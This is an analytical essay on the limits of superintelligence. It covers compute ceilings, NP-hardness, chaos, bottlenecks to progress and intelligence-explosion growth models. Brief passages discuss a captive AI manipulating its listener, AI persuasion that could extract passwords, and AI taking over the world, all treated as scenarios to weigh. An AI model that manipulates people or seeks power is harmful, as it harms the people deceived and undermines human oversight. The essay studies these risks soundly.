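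Better software and chip technology could together raise effective compute by about 18 orders of magnitude. Building more chips could bring the total to 23 using energy captured on Earth, or to 32 using the Sun's entire output. The last nine orders of magnitude would do little for any single mind, since a signal traveling at the speed of light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, but the extra compute could run a great many separate minds.

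The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Forethought projected that a future model would take 10^29 operations to train, 100,000 times the 10^24 in a human lifetime of learning. If each operation were as useful as one in a brain, there would be room for at least five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains. Forethought then added four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution is a blind search that had to work within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. But the 10^24 operations leave out the work evolution did in shaping the brain before birth, and a machine without a similar head start may never learn with as little computation as a child.

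Software may face an exact limit on how efficiently it can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying them is much of the work in training an AI system. With the textbook method, doubling the width of the grids requires eight times as much work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a claimed proof that the best possible method requires about 4.8 times as much for very large grids, as the Czech technology site Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. If the proof is right, no intelligence can find a method that scales better. Programmers could still design AI systems that need fewer multiplications.

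Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with hardware contributing a factor of 1.5, investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Growth at that rate would use up all 23 orders of magnitude in 23 years. Forethought warns that progress could slow long before then, for reasons such as regulation or diminishing returns.

### Problems that grow exponentially

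More computing power helps less when the work needed to solve a problem grows much faster than the problem's size. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, makes this objection in his blog post *Superintelligence*. He is confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves but thinks it far from certain that they can build AI "wildly" more intelligent, because many computations run into an "exponential wall of difficulty".

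His example is NP-hardness. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a yes. In 3-SAT, for instance, the task is to find out whether any setting of a row of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. A proposed setting is easy to check, but finding one by trying them all takes up to 2^n attempts for n switches, so each extra switch doubles the work. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

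A faster computer adds little to a search that tries every setting of a group of on/off switches, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more switches in the same time, and a speedup of all 23 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate would add 76. If most thinking were like this, a mind with a planet's resources would be only slightly ahead of us.

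The technology writer Ramez Naam applied the same idea to designing minds. His argument appears in Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which disputes it. Naam assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This contradicts its own starting point, because by the same rule a team with intelligence 1 could build only an AI with intelligence 1, not 2. If the rule is adjusted to fit what the team achieved, later generations reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and approach a ceiling at four times the team's intelligence. Naam also assumes fixed resources, as Gwern points out, and a generation with more computers could go higher.

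### Why the wall is lower than it looks

NP-hardness concerns methods that always find an exact answer, even in the worst case. Practical problems are often much easier. The travelling salesman problem, a standard NP-hard problem, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be even 0.01 per cent shorter. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the best possible.

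A delivery company needs a good route far more than proof that it is the shortest. But if existing programs already come within 0.01% of the shortest possible length, a superintelligence could barely shorten the drive.

Approximation does not always help either. In 3-SAT, setting the switches at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In another worst-case result, the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any better fraction is NP-hard, even when some setting meets every condition.

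Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that the limits NP-hard problems place on electronic computers plausibly apply to brains too. To outdo us, machines would need only better rules of thumb than ours. Chess and Go show that this is possible. Both games become enormously harder as the board grows, and nobody has worked out perfect play in either, yet machines beat every human at both.

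In cryptography, computational limits do hold in practice. Designers choose ciphers that are hard to break in typical cases, and no amount of computation can break a message encrypted with a truly random secret key that is as long as the message and used only once. A superintelligence that wanted to read such messages would have to get around the encryption, which can be possible even when breaking it is not. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency did this by intercepting computers in the mail, tapping cables, stealing keys and planting weaknesses in software.

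Even the strength of the computational limit is uncertain. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the worst cases of 3-SAT need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed it, are helping to organise an independent review. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo says he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every answer only for problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. The Bekenstein bound implies that no computer in the observable universe could store a problem that large, so this algorithm offers no practical speedup.

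Claimed proofs that problems are hard are just as far from practical use. In November, both companies released proofs that no efficient method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent, a certain sum over the entries of a matrix. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper proves a minimum of 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations for a matrix of width n, where Ω means that the exponent includes an unknown constant factor. If that constant is 1, the minimum for a matrix 1,000 wide is about three million operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The best known method takes about 2^1,000 operations. The true minimum could be anywhere between the two, and whether NP problems have fast solutions remains open.

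### Can a machine learn to think like a person?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. If the proof is correct, exponential growth in the required computation stops AI short of human level, and any AI systems built in the near future are, in the paper's words, "at best decoys".

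They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She wants a method that takes examples of situations and of how people behaved in them, and finds a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way. The program hardly has to be any good. It needs only to satisfy this condition:

chance of a human-like response ≥ share of all responses that would be human-like + a small margin

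The proof compares Ingenia's task with one known to be intractable. In the intractable task, every item from a data source is labelled 0 or 1, and the goal is to tell whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Her method would make this easy, because one could run it on the data and check whether the resulting program does better than a coin toss. It would therefore solve an intractable problem, so it cannot exist.

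Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on arbitrary data, where its failure would not show which case is true. Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the photographs in ImageNet", the proof implies that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines learned to do in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

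Machines can learn to classify photographs because photographs have a great deal of structure, and designers chose networks that suit it. Human behaviour has structure too; a person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij states the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but practical learning systems always build in such assumptions.

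Defenders of the theorem could try to show that human behaviour is unlearnable, but they would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They could also point out that people can carry out almost any procedure by hand, including ones that scramble numbers so thoroughly that no learner could predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down.

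The theorem does not settle whether human-level AI is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is. Children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience, which is evidence that the right starting structure makes the task manageable.

### Which limits are close

Some limits do apply near the human level. Nobody, however intelligent, can break an unbreakable cipher or noticeably shorten a route that is already almost as short as possible. Chaos also limits what any mind can predict about systems such as the weather. The nearest hardware limit is that chips of the present kind can improve only about 200-fold more, which mainly affects very fast minds.

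The physical limits do not rule out a mind far more capable than ours. With today's chips, a data centre drawing one gigawatt could do about 10^22 operations a second, equal to ten million brains if each does 10^15. If a program used those operations as well as a brain does, it could do the 300,000 expert-years of thinking in Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence in about eleven days. If each brain does 10^17 operations a second, the highest estimate Bostrom cited, the program would need three years, and the test allows ten. These times assume thinking of human quality. How much better the thinking could become on the same hardware cannot be calculated from physics alone.

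## How much greater intelligence can achieve in the world

Suppose a breeder needs nine years to develop a new wheat variety, with eight annual growing seasons and a total of one year of thinking between them. A breeder who thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in about nine hours but still waits eight years for the plants. A breeder who thinks at ordinary speed but chooses crosses well enough to need only four seasons finishes in about five years.

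The returns to intelligence in a task are how much more a mind achieves in it by becoming more capable. For this wheat, faster thinking has small returns, but better thinking has large ones. Physics allows far more thinking than humans carry out, but anyone whose plan relies on this also needs to know what the extra thinking would achieve in the plan's field.

### What runs short when thinking is plentiful

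In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks what would run short if intelligence were plentiful. He uses an example from economics, in which an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks they would add more than a little but wouldn't transform the world within days, and he lists five factors that would limit them.

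| Limiting factor | Example | What intelligence might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Invent laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Speed up the building of a bigger accelerator |
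| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Invent tools that measure or alter one part of a complicated system precisely |
| Human constraints | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Help to improve the clinical trial system |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these factors to slow progress heavily at first and less over time, because intelligent systems will find ways around most of them. He also expects AI to help build more capable AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the other factors will still limit the pace. If he is right, his millions of geniuses would deliver most of the benefit, and a far more intelligent system would add comparatively little. But a reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that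 anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

Amodei's evidence for high returns to intelligence comes mainly from biology, where he predicts very rapid medical progress. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries could also have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

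The CRISPR example is good evidence that people overlook important ideas for decades. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because we chose it knowing that it worked, and other neglected ideas would have failed. Repeated success by the same scientists is also ambiguous evidence, since scientists who make a famous discovery get bigger laboratories and better students.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

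More intelligence helps least with intrinsic complexity, and chaos is the clearest case of it. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures today's weather with an error one thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless, and the error doubles every two days:

days until the forecast fails = 2 × log₂(1 / starting error)

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and starts at one thousandth of the size that makes the forecast useless. Ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand, so the forecast fails after about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would cut the starting error to one millionth of that size, and the forecast would last about 40 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. If the forecaster's model of the weather is already perfect, greater intelligence with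 the same instruments would not extend the forecast.

The real atmosphere may be even less predictable than this. Small errors grow faster than large ones, because eddies too small to measure disturb slightly larger motions, which disturb larger ones. Each improvement in measurement would then extend forecasts by less than the one before, and no forecast could reach past a fixed limit, which meteorologists have long put at about two weeks.

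Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to produce two forecasts for each day of 2020, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast until it came close to the actual weather. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. A longer version of the procedure, tested on 61 dates, produced forecasts with some skill for 33 days. But the adjustments relied on records of the weather being predicted, which a forecaster would not have. The same starting conditions reduced the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 per cent at best, so much of the adjustment seems to have compensated for GraphCast's faults. It is not yet known whether anyone can find such starting conditions in time to use them.

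AI weather models often forecast better than models built on the equations of physics, yet tiny errors grow more slowly in the AI models than they should in the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced both facts to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward 24 hours at a time with versions that take shorter steps. The one-hour version behaved more like a real chaotic atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

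By an earlier estimate, learning to forecast from past weather would take about 10^30 years of records, but the AI models learned from about 40 years. The estimate applied to only one way of using the records, and people mistook it for a limit on every way. Nobody has found a similar way to forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has put the most emphasis on chaos as a limit on superintelligence. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. If a camera locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre, its path can be predicted for only three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to about the size of an atom,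 adds only eight or nine more.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos puts low ceilings on some abilities that people care about, including predicting parts of human behaviour, although a superintelligence could still be better than us at predicting averages and finding patterns. The argument applies even to a mind with as much computing power as it wants, limited only by the laws of physics. Because of quantum uncertainty, such a mind could never know a system's starting state exactly, and in a chaotic system that small uncertainty soon becomes large. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows how far chaos in single nerve cells affects what a whole person does.

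AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses stories in which a captive AI says one clever sentence that changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation and eventually leads to the end of the world. It argues that chaos would prevent any mind from planning such a chain of events. The group also doubts that an AI could find the perfect argument by simulating the person it wants to persuade, because wherever the brain's behaviour is chaotic, even the best possible copy might diverge from the original within a second.

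People who reply to the argument mostly accept the mathematics but deny that it matters much. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay observes that an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. Similarly, someone with a good roof doesn't need to know which day it will rain. Another commenter argues that a superintelligence could be far ahead of humanity without being close to omniscient, for example if it could do what ten trillion unusually smart people could do, each at a hundred times human speed.

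*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning useless, humans could not plan either. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is, and chaos theory gives no reason to believe that. People can also control some systems they can't predict. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but the right kind of rapid vibration holds it upright.

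Control usually requires somebody to keep watching and correcting, and it becomes much harder when other people are working against it. Still, the replies are right on the main point, that chaos is good evidence against plans that need a long, exact forecast of one particular event. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence couldn't cure a disease or design a battery. AI Impacts itself doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

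### Games, mathematics, laboratories and politics

Greater intelligence brings very large gains in chess. Players measure skill in Elo points, and someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much over many games. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, so the predicted ratio of their scores is about 100,000 to one. The best computers overtook the best humans at chess in 1997 and are now far better, and they have also far surpassed the best humans at Go. By contrast, nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a competent adult, because either player can always force a draw.

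A machine can also practise chess and Go quickly and without danger. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, became better than any human at chess within hours. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone.

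Skill has limits even in chess. One way to measure a player's superiority is to remove some of their pieces before the game and see whether they still win. A much stronger player can win with fewer pieces, but some handicaps are too great for anyone. A player with only a king cannot win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

Mathematics resembles chess in that nobody has to wait for an experiment and a computer can check a finished proof. It also allows one mind to surpass everyone else combined. In an example of Grace's, several people can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten. Together they still can't solve a ten, so a system only slightly better than the best mathematician would be ahead of all of them. This applies only to problems that depend on one person's insight, and not to a long proof that a large team can split into a thousand manageable parts.

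The claimed proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn of 2026 suggest that AI can now compete with the best mathematicians on some famous problems. The evidence suggests that AI does less well in research without an endpoint as clear as a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show a lasting limit.

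Laboratory science depends more on equipment and time. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, joined it. Someone a little cleverer than von Neumann would have made only a little more difference, because the project also needed factories and materials. But a mind that replaced all the scientists might have saved years by avoiding approaches that failed.

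Political success seems to depend less on intelligence than success in chess does. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts discusses, cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. AI Impacts suggests instead that extra intelligence brings a smaller benefit in such jobs, so charm or other skills count for more. The data also cover only who becomes mayor, and a more intelligent candidate might govern much better even if they were less likely to win the election.

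Politics is also a contest, so what a party gains from greater intelligence depends on what its opponents have. A party might win every close seat if it alone had a superhuman campaign strategist, but if every party had one, they would still be competing for the same number of seats. Grace expects something similar in law, where incredible AI prosecutors would face incredible AI defence lawyers.

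### Two predictions put to the test

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They said the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Their reason is that both tasks have a high irreducible error, the error that remains after the best possible use of the available information, and that people are already close to that limit. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the best possible estimate from the available information is that a government has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the year. Over many questions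 like this, a perfect forecaster who says 70 per cent will have an average error of 0.21. A person who says 60 per cent will average 0.22, so the perfect forecaster does better by only 0.01.

But perhaps a better mind could work out from the same newspapers that the government's chance was really 95 per cent. In such cases, a forecaster who says 95 per cent will average a score of less than 0.05, while one who says 60 will average 0.17. Human results alone can't show which situation we are in, because the best human score is not necessarily the best possible score.

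In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. The win is surprising if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, but it does not refute the prediction. The AI beat the other entrants individually, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had teams of trained people in mind. On the 70 per cent question, one team member might say 50 per cent and another 90. Each would have an average error of 0.25, but the average of their forecasts is 70 per cent, which has an average error of 0.21. An AI that said 65 per cent would have an average error of 0.2125, so it would easily beat each person but lose narrowly to the pair. Luck may also have contributed to a win in a single tournament, and the prediction covers only geopolitical questions. To refute it, an AI would have to beat a trained team on many such questions by a margin too large to be chance.

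The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The nearly threefold difference is a meaningful advantage over trained humans.

The remaining condition is that people must be persuaded to act against their self-interest. In an earlier experiment, AI systems tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies here, because donors may be glad to have given their money. Talking people into revealing their passwords or signing a ruinous contract would meet the condition, but researchers could hardly run that experiment without harming someone. The prediction therefore still stands as worded,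 but the reasoning behind it looks much weaker, because if professional canvassers were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, nobody could have raised nearly three times as much as they did.

Narayanan and Kapoor also said they were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. An AI that outperforms people because it never gets tired could therefore count as a refutation of their view or as an exception to it, though its practical effect on fundraising or fraud would be the same either way.

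### Diminishing returns and other advantages

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues more broadly that intelligence has diminishing returns. He writes that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving. It helps less with most real decisions, because they concern people, markets, ecosystems and other things whose future is uncertain and about which reliable information is limited. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could use them to predict who will commit a particular crime at a particular moment, because nobody has data on what each person is feeling and doing.

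Heylighen similarly argues that the recent jump in AI systems' ability came from absorbing what billions of people had already discovered and written down. Most of that material is now used up, and a machine that only reasons from existing knowledge will learn little more about the world. New knowledge has to come from observation and experiment, and he thinks people working together with AI, robots and instruments will do this best.

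This argument is good against a machine that becomes all-powerful by thinking alone in a data centre, but less convincing against superintelligence with access to laboratories. Amodei imagines AI that chooses experiments, directs the robots or people who carry them out and invents new measuring instruments. Such a system would produce data as well as analyse them. Heylighen may be right that it would need human help to do this, but plenty of companies would provide it. The total gain can also be large even with diminishing returns. If each doubling of ability cut the time needed to develop a drug by only a tenth, seven doublings would still cut it by more than half.

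Grace asks instead whether intelligence reliably beats other advantages. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system might have none of them. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Among humans, Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, doesn't have major influence, and elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than their voters. Grace estimates very roughly that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

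She also argues that humans owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. Someone twice as intelligent as everyone else today would have a larger share of the same technology, rather than technology twice as good, because almost all of it is other people's work.

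The gnats are a poor example, since elephants have little reason to want to rule them. The income figures are more relevant, but they describe differences between individual people, and Grace's argument is explicitly about AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her argument is therefore a good reason to expect modest results from substantially higher individual intelligence. But a strong superintelligence can, by definition, outdo a whole field of experts, and Grace accepts that an entity on the scale of a society could achieve what societies achieve. She also thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations could probably take over the world.

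But her point about other advantages applies at any level of intelligence. An AI with no property, no legal rights and nobody's trust is like a chess player who starts without most of the pieces. How much this matters depends on whether the AI is acting for itself. A drug company that uses an AI to design medicines already has the money, laboratories and lawyers, so the AI doesn't need its own.

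## Whether AI development would reach strong superintelligence or level off

AI companies already use AI systems to write code, run experiments and design parts of later systems. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. I. J. Good expected this process to leave human intelligence far behind. It could also level off after a few rounds, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

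Genewein and colleagues describe three ways the process can work and compare them with how humans became more capable. An AI system can improve the code, chips or training methods of its successor, as evolution changed human genes. It can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions for its successor to learn from, as people learn from books. Groups of systems can also divide their work and use the savings to grow. Human genes change slowly, so people owe most of their recent gains to culture and cooperation, whereas programmers can change an AI system's code quickly.

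### The growth equation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that is common in recent models of the process:

growth in A per year = k × A^r

Here A is a measure of capability, k sets the initial pace, and r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. An economic theory of how research produces new ideas gives the value of r:

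r = 1 + λ − β

λ (lambda) measures the gains from extra researchers. Doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and λ is usually below 1 because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When A doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. The theory gives this r only if A stands for the efficiency of AI software, so that each doubling of A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

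Suppose λ is 0.6. Each time A doubles, the doubled workforce makes progress about 1.52 times as fast. If β is 0.4, harder ideas slow progress by a factor of 1.32, so the growth rate rises by 15 per cent and r is 1.2. If β is 0.8, harder ideas slow progress by a factor of 1.74, so the growth rate falls by 13 per cent and r is 0.8. The table starts with A at 1 and k at 1 per year, and includes ordinary exponential growth (r = 1) for comparison.

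| Years | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
| 10 | 243 | about 22,000 | no value |

With r at 1.2, A equals (1 − t/5)^−5 after t years, which becomes infinite at five years. With r at 0.8, A equals (1 + t/5)^5, which grows more slowly than any exponential but never stops growing. AI would still be 243 times as efficient after a decade, so there can be a great deal of progress without an explosion. The dates also depend on k. At a tenth of the initial pace, A in the first case would take 50 years to become infinite.

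Nobody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord takes the infinity to mean that the equation must stop fitting before that point, although it could fit well through an enormous rise in capability. He also warns that measurements of intelligence are rough, while very small differences can change the result near the borderline, which is β = 0.6 in the example.

### How long each round takes

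A company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can help build the next one. The equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous. Ord calls the length of one round of this process the generation time, and shows that if it stays above some minimum, A can't become infinite by any given date. Only a finite number of rounds fit in before that date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. A blow-up requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

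In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who work on faster chips and also run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, because chips take time to make, the first five doublings take just under four years and speed then doubles every month. Speed would grow 4,096-fold each year, but this growth is exponential and never becomes infinite.

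Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. An AI system can rewrite the instructions that organise its own work within seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better training methods take months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced way of printing chips could take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly identifies the length of the development cycle as a limit on how far feedback can amplify itself when research is moving fast. In its model, several companies that learn from one another can together pass the point where feedback amplifies itself, even if none of them would alone.

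According to Ord, AI progress would most plausibly start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI takes over more of the work, settle into much faster exponential growth once machines do all of it, and finally level off. Even without a blow-up, the pace might not be safe or manageable. If AI made research just ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### More researchers or better ones

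A blow-up in this equation would be a blow-up in the amount of AI research labour. Ord says that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" and does not model an explosion of intelligence itself. He thinks it may still be useful as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) illustrates the gap by comparing first-year computer science students with Alec Radford, the lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first GPT models. If only efficiency counted, enough of these students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. The paper's alternative model therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. A value of r above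 1 is good evidence for a vast supply of research at the current quality, but only indirect evidence for qualitatively better minds.

Growth will also stop somewhere, and Ord lists limits at very different levels. The highest are the limits of intelligence itself, followed by the limits on energy and on silicon chips. Growth could stop at a lower level if the best possible neural network falls far short of what some other method could do with the same chips, if the training data lacks skills that nobody has put into words, or if the first AI systems in the loop have weaknesses that prevent further progress.

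Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop significantly below the highest of these ceilings, a nearly perfect reasoner, though some discussions assume it would continue until it produced one. He also thinks two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels. An explosion could make AI a thousand times as efficient and then reach the limits of neural networks, leaving the world with a huge number of excellent researchers but no strong superintelligence.

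### A dispute about the cost of ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that accelerating growth is very unlikely to last long enough to leave humans far behind. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence. His doubts concern the growth after that, and he gives five reasons for them:

1. A claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.
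2. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
4. Growth runs into scarce resources and the laws of physics.
5. Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He supports the second reason with data from several fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to the approval of more than forty new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He illustrates the third with a computer program. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the rest, the program can become at most ten times faster.

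Thorstad also objects to Chalmers's use of Turing as evidence that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. He argues that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but couldn't design a computer. This is a strong reply, because one early success can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements.

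The fifth reason is weaker than it looks. Thorstad cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. But chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so, as Ord points out, linear progress in Elo points is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting is a better example, because chaos means that each extra day of forecast multiplies the computing power required.

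Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, accept that ideas get harder to find but conclude that automating research could still make growth explosive. In their economic model, automation strengthens two feedback loops: better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation fitted to recent AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation spread quickly enough.

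Both sides can accept the same facts about the history of computer chips. Thorstad reports that keeping chips improving at a steady rate took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold over that period. An 18-fold increase is hard for a human workforce to achieve and can't be repeated forever. But if AI does the research, and each doubling of chip capacity doubles the number of AI researchers, the same improvement in chips increases the workforce three-million-fold, when only an 18-fold increase is needed. In the growth equation, these figures make β about a fifth of λ, so r is well above 1. Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison, and note that a company could start running 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work.

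This calculation favours Davidson and colleagues only if chip research is limited by the amount of thinking researchers can do. A large part of the 18-fold increase paid for equipment and experiments, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars however many AI researchers help to plan it. For the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on any field therefore depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. λ may not stay constant either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models wrongly assume that research can be split among any number of researchers, so that the ten-millionth doubling of the workforce would help as much as the first. It still forecasts that automated research will produce an explosion in technology, but later than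 those models predict.

Davidson and colleagues also disagree with Thorstad less than their conclusions suggest, because they model technology and economic output, whereas he is sceptical about growth in general intelligence. Billions of fast, human-quality AI systems could produce explosive economic growth even if Thorstad is right that no machine will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

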